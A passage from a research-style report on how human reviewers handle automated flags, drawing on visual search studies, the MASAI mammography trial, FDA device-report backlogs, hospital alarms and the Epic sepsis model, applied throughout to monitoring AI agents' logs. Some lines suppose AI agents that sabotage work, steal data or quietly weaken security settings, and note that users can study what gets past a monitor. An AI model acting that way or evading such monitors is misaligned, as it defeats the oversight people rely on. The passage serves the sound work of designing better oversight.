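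*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but every image without a target now produced a false alarm. The effect returned when another team added a step in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target.

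#### Feedback

Telling reviewers how each case turned out can make them miss more. Caruso and colleagues compare two experiments with very similar methods, in which people who got feedback on every image missed more rare targets than people who got none. In a test with road hazards, the tendency to miss rare targets appeared only when people got feedback. Accurate feedback probably teaches people how rare the targets are, so after hundreds of correct "nothing there" answers, they expect the next image to be empty too. Researchers have also reversed this tendency by giving people who read mammograms exaggerated feedback about their misses, which led them to call too many images abnormal.

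Reviewers who get no feedback and see few real violations may instead gradually start counting milder conduct as violations. Levari and colleagues, whose work Caruso and colleagues discuss, had people sort ambiguous items one at a time. As one category became rarer, people stretched its definition to cover items they would earlier have left out. Experiments on visual search haven't reliably found this effect, but judging a flagged session is often more like sorting than searching, because the reviewer has the whole session in view and must decide whether it counts as a violation. If reviewers did stretch their definition of a violation, the measured false-alarm share would fall without any change in the check or the traffic.

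#### Inserted test cases

An inserted test case is one with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work. Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener if they catch it. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard have to take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases also help people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and gave feedback only on those. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, which tracked eye movements, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68% to 76%. People looked first at items that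 resembled the inserted targets, but they didn't examine more items before giving up.

This way of searching also limits the benefit. When people had to look for either a T or an O, and every test case contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Reviewers who regularly see planted transcripts of data theft may therefore get better at noticing data theft but not sabotage. Their score on the planted transcripts also doesn't measure how well they notice kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

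Studies disagree on how much inserted test cases increase false alarms. Chen and Howe wanted to replace double reading, in which two people read every image, with a single reader who also saw many test images. The test images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred discs in place of tumours, people found more targets and raised more false alarms, but their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. In earlier work they review, bursts of images with frequent targets improved judgement among airport screeners and among specialists who look for cervical cancer, but only made people less reluctant to report targets in the 2007 luggage experiment. Across these studies, people report more targets after seeing more of them,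 though the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

Changing what reviewers expect takes a lot of work. For one in ten of the cases in the daily queue of 10,089 flags to contain a problem, someone would have to supply about 1,020 convincing test sessions a day, and reading them would add 170 hours to the existing 1,680. A few test cases take much less work and can still measure how much reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggest this use for hospitals. The 100 cases inserted in their own study revealed a miss rate of 30% but did not lower it. With 50 cancers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a small set of test cases can reveal a serious problem but not a gradual decline in reviewers' accuracy.

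Becker and colleagues add that scattered test cases might show when someone's performance dips and they need a break. The experiments described here did not test whether a break would help.

#### Second readers

A second reader, like a second automated check, is useful only if the two make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30% of real problems at random, both will miss only 9%. Chen and Howe note that the second searcher in the 2007 experiments tended to miss what the first had missed, but Becker and colleagues cite another study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect.

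The kind of target may explain some of this disagreement. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish misses that happen at random from misses that recur whenever a target appears in the same place in the same scene. They found that misses of clearly visible targets were mostly random, while misses of harder targets were more systematic. A second reviewer should therefore be good at catching an obvious violation that the first reviewer skimmed past, but less useful for a subtle one that most reviewers would misjudge.

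### When most alarms are false

People in these search experiments looked through every image, whether or not software had marked anything suspicious in it. People who review flags, however, see only the cases an automated check picked out, and they soon learn how often the check is wrong.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. About a tenth responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

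Answering alarms only as often as they are true is a poor strategy if a miss is serious. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone answers a quarter of them at random, they will miss three-quarters of the real events. Under the cost rule for thresholds, they should answer every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The people in these experiments had another task to do, and their alarms were far more reliable than flags with a precision of 0.9%. Log reviewers have to open every case in their queue, so they would probably show the same habit by skimming.

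Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the harm from false alarms and missed events. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while an automated aid watched a second display for failures. Some had an aid prone to false alarms, and others had one prone to missing failures. The aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more. It reduced both compliance, meaning the students' readiness to act when it sounded an alarm, and reliance on it when it was silent. The aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

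The experiment counts against an earlier view that false alarms only weaken people's response to alarms and misses only weaken their trust in silence, though it tested just 32 students on one simulated system and doesn't settle the matter. The students could also check the second display themselves when they stopped trusting the aid, whereas a log reviewer sees unflagged sessions only if the organisation sets aside time to sample them.

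Both experiments bear on alert fatigue, but people who answer fewer alarms because they have learned that most are false aren't necessarily tired. Rest would help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who has correctly learned that 99% of flags are false will still know that after resting.

### Reviewers who see an AI system's verdict

People who trust automated advice can make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main set were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about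 46%.

The risk is probably greater when reviewers have trouble judging the case for themselves. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), explosives without the other parts of a bomb often look like a harmless organic mass in X-ray images, even to well-trained screeners. Airports therefore use software that marks possible explosives, but a screener who can't recognise the explosive has little basis for overruling the software.

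When most flags are correct, reviewers can also become too ready to agree with them. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Searchers were more inclined to say a target was there and raised more false alarms. If automated triage sends reviewers only near-certain violations, they might therefore start confirming flags out of routine, which would be especially worrying if the result is a ban on someone's account.

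Having an AI system explain its verdict may not help reviewers spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in maze tasks when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Both findings could be true if explanations help only when they save the reviewer work in checking. A list of the exact commands an agent used to delete files is quick to compare with the log, while a fluent paragraph about the agent's intentions is much harder to check. Such accounts can also be persuasive, as when Anthropic initially trusted its models' stated belief that they were in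 a simulation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who simply got the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. A manager who chooses review software by asking reviewers which version they prefer might therefore pick one that leads to more errors.

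### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was a large randomised test of automated triage in Swedish breast screening, with real cases and professional readers. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial changed this for about half of 105,934 women, and Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

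A commercial AI system gave each of these women's examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The system also labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to two readers as usual.

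Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the system's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and switched the marks on. The researchers showed the score to tell radiologists whether cancer was common or rare among the examinations they were reading. They hoped to use the influence of prevalence to make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones.

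The trial's main outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts of interval cancers below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

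| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same number of false alarms. Total reading time may have fallen by less than 44%, because the examinations still read by two radiologists were those the AI system rated most suspicious, and these may well take longer to read.

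The result for interval cancers is weaker than the table suggests. Lund University reports 12% fewer, but Gommers and colleagues give a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading could be more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. This is good evidence that halving the readings did no great harm, but it remains uncertain whether AI-supported reading prevented any interval cancers.

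The sensitivity figures also need care. The researchers divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but its group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the standard group. Two readers would probably have found many of the extra cancers at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The standard group may have had just as many such cancers still undiagnosed, in which case its true sensitivity was lower than 73.8%.

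Radiologists in the trial deferred to the AI system much less than those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The system labelled 655 examinations extra high risk, and despite their instructions the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to dismiss flags with keeping false alarms low. Hiding the marks until the end may have helped, as may the radiologists' experience, since 11 of the 16 read over 5,000 examinations a year. The trial can't separate these influences. It tested single reading, visible scores and marked images together, and nobody knows how well single reading would have worked without the other two.

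Another way of combining people and AI has produced a much smaller gain. Hernström and colleagues discuss a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which an AI system worked alongside one radiologist. If the AI scored an examination above a threshold, two radiologists discussed the case while looking at its output. In this study and a smaller one from Hungary, one reader with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two readers did. Hernström and colleagues think that MASAI's larger gain of 29% might be due to different software or to its radiologists having the AI information while they were still reading. The comparison studies also used a paired design, which applies both methods to the same women's examinations. This makes detection easier to compare, but it leaves no separate group of women whose later interval cancers could show whether one method had missed more.

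### From mammograms to AI logs

Every mammogram in MASAI had at least one human reader, and the AI score determined which ones got a second. The trial therefore supports giving the most suspicious flags a second review and the rest a single review. But an AI monitor that flags 1% of traffic leaves the other 99% unread, and the trial provides much less evidence about whether it is safe to leave those low-scoring sessions unread.

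The researchers could also find out what they had missed. Biopsies showed whether recalled women had cancer, a cancer registry recorded diagnoses, and most dangerous tumours that escaped screening would eventually cause symptoms. But if an agent quietly weakens a security setting, people may never find out. Without such follow-up, an operator could count the hours triage saved but not the bad sessions it missed, which are the equivalent of interval cancers. The nearest substitute is to review a random sample of unflagged sessions, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of a few thousand will often contain no bad sessions.

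Breast cancer also changes slowly compared with the behaviour of AI systems, and tumours don't adapt to the scanner. Even so, the score needed monitoring, because its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each risk group and only 7.2% landed in the top group in the trial. A score calibrated on one AI model's sessions could drift much further when the next model arrives, and a user who wants to evade the check can study what gets through.

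An operator auditing AI systems can borrow MASAI's method more easily than its numbers. MASAI randomised examinations automatically after the images had been taken, so the women and the staff who took the images didn't know which kind of reading would follow. An operator could randomise flagged sessions in the same way, sending half to one reviewer and half to two, with known test cases spread evenly across both groups. Reviewers could record their own verdicts before seeing the AI system's reasons. Such a trial would show how many of the known problems each arrangement misses and how many hours it takes, which the operator can't learn from a study of mammograms.

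## Medical devices: audits of the FDA's report queue and counts of hospital alarms

In the MASAI trial, later diagnoses revealed some of the cancers that readers had missed. The FDA has no comparable follow-up for the reports it receives about medical devices. But since the 1980s, government auditors have examined how the agency handles those reports, and their findings show what happens when reports keep arriving faster than staff can review them.

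### What a device report proves

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that one of their devices may have caused or helped cause. They must also report any malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, but only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent substantial harm to the public. According to the FDA, importers report deaths and serious injuries to both the agency and the manufacturer, but malfunctions only to the manufacturer. Hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but don't have to report malfunctions.

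The words "may have" make the threshold for reporting low, so a report can be proper even if the device worked as it should. In 2018 Medtronic reported a death involving an insulin pump that was hard to program. The company later attributed the death to a stroke and pneumonia, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Often nobody can determine whether the device contributed, for instance because a hospital threw away a disposable device before the manufacturer could test it.

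The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made an early count of how often the reported device was at fault. According to a summary of GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), the FDA tentatively identified a cause in half of the reports it evaluated, and the device was the cause in 77% of those. Precision, the share of reports in which the device was identified as the cause, is therefore 77% if the unresolved half is left out and about 39% if the unresolved reports count as false alarms.

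### The queue from 1984 to 2025

Reporting became compulsory for manufacturers in 1984, and the number of reports has grown enormously since then.

| Period | Reports a year | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1984 | About 2,500, all voluntary | – |
| The first three years of compulsory reporting | About 18,000 | A constant backlog, including over 10,000 malfunction reports |
| 1995 | About 100,000 | About 48,900 malfunction reports delayed, many until 1996 |
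| 2007 | 150,210 | Only 10% of malfunction reports assigned to analysts |
| 2025 | 2–4 million | Staff skipping checks on recalls |

The 1989 audit found problems that more analysts alone would not have solved. Analysts had no written procedures for judging reports and lacked data-processing skills, and their system did not detect trends well. They closed about 62% of reports by filing them as baseline data, and about a third never received a standard verdict. The reports were also repetitive, since ten kinds of device accounted for 63% of them.

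The next surge came in the early 1990s, when silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), the contractor that typed reports into the database had no money for more staff, so the FDA told it to enter reports of deaths and serious injuries immediately and leave the rest until later. About 48,900 malfunction reports piled up between March 1994 and April 1995, and some waited nearly two years.

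Fifteen analysts (14 nurses and one nuclear medicine technologist) evaluated the reports, and the FDA expected over 152,000 in fiscal year 1997. Divided equally over 250 working days, that would be about 40 reports per analyst per day, or 12 minutes for each if the analyst did nothing else. A computer screened out reports of known complications and passed only a sample of these to the analysts, so the FDA didn't expect them to read every report.

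The FDA defended its choice to process reports of deaths and injuries first, saying that staff had screened the delayed malfunction reports for urgent hazards and that the backlog had not endangered the public. GAO objected that malfunction reports are valuable because nobody has been hurt yet. Some reports may also become important only when combined with similar ones, which can't happen until they are in the database.

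Two of GAO's examples show why both arguments have some merit. In 1985 an infant was electrocuted after a sibling plugged a lead from a breathing monitor into a power cord. The FDA issued a safety alert and wrote to 31 manufacturers within four months. Ranking by severity suits a case like this, in which a single severe event reveals the hazard. But the FDA's 1995 alert about hospital beds drew on 102 reports of trapped patients over more than five years. The agency had to analyse them together to find that headboards, footboards and mattresses were involved as well as side rails.

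Because of the backlog, FDA analysts also stopped closing each case with a conclusion about its probable cause, which the agency considered too much work. GAO examined 30 reports, and 29 contained neither a final cause nor a corrective action. The FDA could show that 1,099 of its 4,365 recalls from 1985 to 1995 were associated with reports, but not what share of reports had been useful or how long it took to act on a serious one. An organisation that stops recording conclusions to save time can no longer calculate its precision, so it has no sound basis for deciding which reports to stop reading.

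#### The inspector general's findings

In 2009 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reported on how the FDA handled medical device reports from 2003 to 2007. Shapiro, a lawyer who argues for abolishing malfunction reports, summarises the findings in *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform* (2010). Analysts received only 10% of malfunction reports and read fewer than a third of those within 30 days. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) gives the same reading times but applies them to device reports in general.

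Analysts were no better at reading the most urgent reports on time. They read fewer than 1% of these five-day reports within five days of receipt from 2003 to 2006, and 6% in 2007. Manufacturers filed only 54 of them in 2007, about one a week, so the number of urgent reports can't explain the delay. Perhaps nobody reliably picked them out of the other 150,000 reports. A priority rule helps only if something moves urgent cases to the front of the queue and someone checks that this happens.

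The inspector general concluded that the FDA did not use the reports systematically to detect safety problems. That conclusion rested partly on missing paperwork, so the agency may have acted on more reports than its files showed. Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient* adds that only 5% of onsite inspections between 2000 and 2003 referred to specific report numbers. According to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*, the FDA responded that a new computer system would document follow-up more fully by the end of 2010.

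Shapiro went further and argued for dropping malfunction reports. If analysts don't read most of them, he reasoned, manufacturers are spending a great deal on records that the agency rarely consults. Without them, staff might be able to read every report of a death or injury on time. An FDA official had already objected in the 1997 audit that without malfunction reports, the agency would learn about a dangerous device only after it had hurt someone. The disagreement depends on whether unread reports are useless. They may still have some value because a computer can count them and detect a sudden rise, but only if they are in the database and someone investigates the rise.

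The FDA now says it reviews all the device reports it receives. If a person spent ten minutes on each, two million reports a year would take about 333,000 hours, the work of roughly 170 people, and four million would take twice that. Much of this review is therefore probably automated or very brief.

### Summary reports and what they hid

Bundling similar reports is an obvious way to shorten such a queue. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, explained the idea in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. Thousands of reports were arriving each month for about 15 reviewers, and many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed letting manufacturers apply for exemptions and instead send a spreadsheet of well-known problems every quarter, half-year or year. Reviewers could then check it for anything new or any sudden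 increase.

The FDA called this alternative summary reporting. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, dates the programme to 1997 in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, while Kessler remembers a launch in 2000. Shuren says the agency granted 108 exemptions in all. He credits the programme with freeing staff to look for new hazards but doesn't estimate the time saved. Companies reported over 480,000 injuries and malfunctions this way in 2017. Reading each report for ten minutes would have taken about 80,000 hours.

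The spreadsheets did not appear in MAUDE, the public database of device reports. In 2016 the FDA received reports of 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers through the public route and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden one, so the public database held fewer than 1% of the total. After a stapler locked during an operation, one surgeon searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Device safety specialists at the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals, had never heard of the programme, and neither had a former FDA commissioner.

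Hiding the reports also distorted trends. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. A researcher who didn't know about the rule change could easily have concluded that the staples had become more dangerous.

After the investigation, the FDA released the old data in June 2019. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million for blood glucose meters and 2.1 million for dental implants. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total at more than six million. KFF's figure may be too low because it counted each report number only once, and some companies had reused numbers.

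Summary reporting also relied heavily on manufacturers to sort their own cases. The spreadsheets were not supposed to include deaths, apart from certain deaths involving older heart valves. KFF found 176 deaths in them, 59 of which were ineligible, and only eight of those 59 appeared to have been revised later. The FDA said it contacted manufacturers when it spotted such cases, and that ineligible deaths made up only 0.001% of all summary reports.

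The FDA was slow to close the programme. In 2017 it began revoking exemptions and required the remaining companies to file a public companion report stating the number of events in each summary. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that the agency still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the old route in the first nine months of 2018. The last 13 manufacturers lost their exemptions when the FDA formally ended the programme.

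Its replacement, the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, still allows bundled reports but makes them public. Manufacturers can combine malfunction reports once a quarter, but not reports of deaths or serious injuries. They must file a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem, and state how many malfunctions it covers. The FDA can demand individual reports about an eligible device if it needs them to deal with a public health issue.

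This design fixes the worst faults of the old one, but manufacturers can now report a new malfunction in a quarterly summary instead of within 30 days. KFF also points out that a summary of 156 events looks like a single report in MAUDE unless the reader notices the number. More than 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types, were eligible for summary reporting in 2019, so anyone who counts reports instead of events could badly underestimate how often devices fail.

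### Late reports

Late reports from manufacturers also delay the FDA's review. AHCJ, an association of health journalists, describes a March 2025 study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues in the British Medical Journal. They examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within 30 days of the event and 9.1% more than 180 days after it. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

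Late reports also tended to arrive in bunches, with many from one manufacturer in a single month. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of them. Becton Dickinson, one of the manufacturers with the most, said its late reports came from a retrospective search of two million service records after an inspection. The search probably improved the FDA's information about these devices, but it also produced the kind of burst that overwhelms reviewers. A staffing plan based on average monthly volume would have left no capacity for it.

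### Recall checks skipped for lack of staff

Recalls, in which manufacturers remove or correct faulty devices, give the FDA another queue. It is supposed to check that each recall reached the hospitals and patients concerned, then formally terminate the recall once the manufacturer has done everything reasonable. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) examined 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

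FDA officials told GAO that they often lacked the staff to review manufacturers' progress reports or to visit hospitals and other customers. They gave priority to the most dangerous recalls and to the early stages of each recall, and gave low priority to terminating recalls. The average time to classify the most serious recalls, one of the early stages, fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024.

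The effects of this choice appear in the last stage, termination. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months after the manufacturer completes it, but GAO found that 74% took longer. GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is over four calendar months, so its measure was lenient. The most serious recalls took an average of 263 business days at this stage, compared with 269 for moderate ones, so any priority they received had disappeared by then. These averages cover only the 1,408 recalls that the FDA had terminated, and could be longer if the unfinished ones were included.

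FDA officials already knew about the delays. They checked a dashboard monthly that showed how long each stage was taking, and GAO had found in 2011 that terminations were frequently late. But the agency still needed people to reduce the delays. It began hiring three more people for recalls and arranged a contract for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring, and the contract was cancelled. By then officials also considered their workforce plan obsolete.

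GAO recommended that the department work out how many people the FDA needs to oversee recalls and what skills they should have, and the department agreed. The plan would have to include work that staff currently skip, such as visits, because an estimate based only on completed work would understate the staff needed.

### Counting alarms in intensive care

Hospital alarms are much easier to count than device failures, because monitors can store each alarm with the signals that caused it. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris, Zègre-Hemsey and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at one US medical centre for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only on a screen or in the log, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight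 minutes.

The researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms from the stored signals, and 88.8% were false. Even correct alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The 88.8% figure applies only to the types of alarm the researchers judged, not to all 2.5 million, many of which were for technical faults or measurements crossing a limit.

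#### Whether false alarms slow people down

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin, Zander and colleagues measured how staff responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done in their count. They filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was required for 87% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly if they had heard more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

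A larger study by the same group, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017), did not confirm this apparent alert fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues analysed 551 hours of video from a ward, where only 50 of 11,745 alarms called for action. The number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no clear difference to response times, but nurses slowed by about 15% with each hour of the shift. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about 1.2 minutes, compared with about 10 minutes for other alarms.

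Nurses therefore seem to have judged which alarms mattered rather than becoming equally slow to answer all of them. This is sensible when alarms differ so much in value, but it will fail if a serious problem sets off an alarm that usually means nothing. The shift effect suggests that tiredness matters too, though other duties building up during the day might also explain it.

### The Epic sepsis model

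Software that predicts illness raises alerts from patients' records much as a monitor raises flags from an AI system's logs. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They identified sepsis cases from the patients' records, whether or not the model had flagged the patient.

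| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The false-alarm share was 88%, almost the same as for the heart alarms in Drew and colleagues' study. But here the researchers could also count the missed cases, and this result was more damaging because the model flagged only 33% of stays with sepsis. A hospital that reviewed only its alerts could have calculated the 88% but would not have found the 1,709 missed cases.

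Many of the model's 843 correct flags also added little, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in those patients. Only 183 of these patients, or 7% of everyone with sepsis, had not received antibiotics promptly.

Timing also affects the measured accuracy. Kamran, Tjandra, Heiler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The figure was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, hardly better than chance, using only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model's scores may therefore have reflected doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered.

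An inaccurate alert can still help if it prompts quick action. Tarabichi, Cheng, Bar-Shain and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at another US hospital to care with or without visible alerts from Epic's model. Both doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial tested the alert together with a team that was ready to respond, so it doesn't contradict the finding of poor accuracy in Michigan. Epic has also revised its model since the Michigan test, and the newer version needs its own validation.

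### Drug alerts and tiers

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

Doctors can wrongly dismiss an alert, so the override rate can overstate the share of false alarms. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged only about 53% appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. If a hospital had switched off the alerts that doctors dismissed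 most often, it would have lost few useful allergy alerts but many kidney alerts that patients needed for their safety.

A tiered system interrupts people only for the more serious alerts. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia, Gorman and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital interrupted doctors in the same way for every alert. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, asked doctors for a reason if they overrode a moderate alert, and showed minor alerts without interrupting.

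Doctors complied with 29% of the interruptive alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%, but it was 100% because the software did not let doctors continue. The moderate alerts, where compliance was also 29% and 10%, are better evidence that tiers changed doctors' behaviour. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and compliance doesn't prove that patients came to less harm.

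*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle, Piepenbrink and colleagues, 2014) describes a before-and-after study on one ward at Boston Medical Center, which avoids the problem of comparing different hospitals. Staff widened the limits for heart-rate alarms and removed duplicates. They also upgraded the remaining heart-rate alarms, many of which had previously reset themselves, so that a nurse had to respond to each one. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967.

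Such a large drop is unlikely to be chance, and it came from changing settings rather than from better sensors or more nurses. It is harder to establish whether the change was safe. Life-threatening events are rare on a single ward, so several weeks could pass without one even if the new settings were harmful. The mix of patients or something else may also have changed between the two periods. A stronger test would introduce the new settings on many wards at different, randomly chosen times and count emergencies as well as alarms.

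### Harm that nobody reported or flagged

Drew and colleagues could examine millions of alarms because the monitors had logged them, but their false-alarm share doesn't measure how many dangerous heart rhythms set off no alarm. To find those, someone would have had to read the heart signals from periods without alarms. Wong and colleagues could estimate missed sepsis cases only because hospital records let them identify sepsis without the model.

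Device reports have the same gap, and it appears to be large. GAO found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to do so. If that pattern still holds, sorting reports by severity can't correct it, because many of the most serious problems never reach the FDA.

Comparing two sources can reveal some of the missing cases. From 1992 to 1995, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA, while hospitals and other facilities reported 978, although they were also supposed to report deaths. An FDA official called the difference of nearly 5,000 a gross estimate of possible under-reporting. The estimate is rough because manufacturers had to report some deaths that they did not believe their device had caused, while facilities reported only those they thought a device had contributed to. The comparison also cannot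 detect deaths that neither group reported.

Reading patients' records gives a more complete picture. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* cites an estimate that medical care harmed 27% of Medicare patients hospitalized in October 2008, and finds that few such events reached state reporting systems. These figures cover all hospital care, so they can't be used to estimate harm from devices.

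Inspections sometimes uncover problems that companies have not reported. In 2023 an FDA investigator visited a company that made warming blankets for patients with hypothermia and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for reporting them. It recalled the blankets in December 2024, after a warning letter from the FDA. Reading the report queue faster would not have revealed the burns, because the queue contained no reports of them.

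## Bank model risk management: ranking models by importance and monitoring them

Banks know in advance which models they run, so they can set priorities much earlier than the FDA, which decides which device reports to read only after they arrive. These models turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Few people can judge them properly, so banks rank their models by how much an error could matter and spend most of their experts' time on the highest-ranked ones.

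The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on April 17, 2026, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. Its 2011 predecessor was SR 11-7.

### Inventory and materiality

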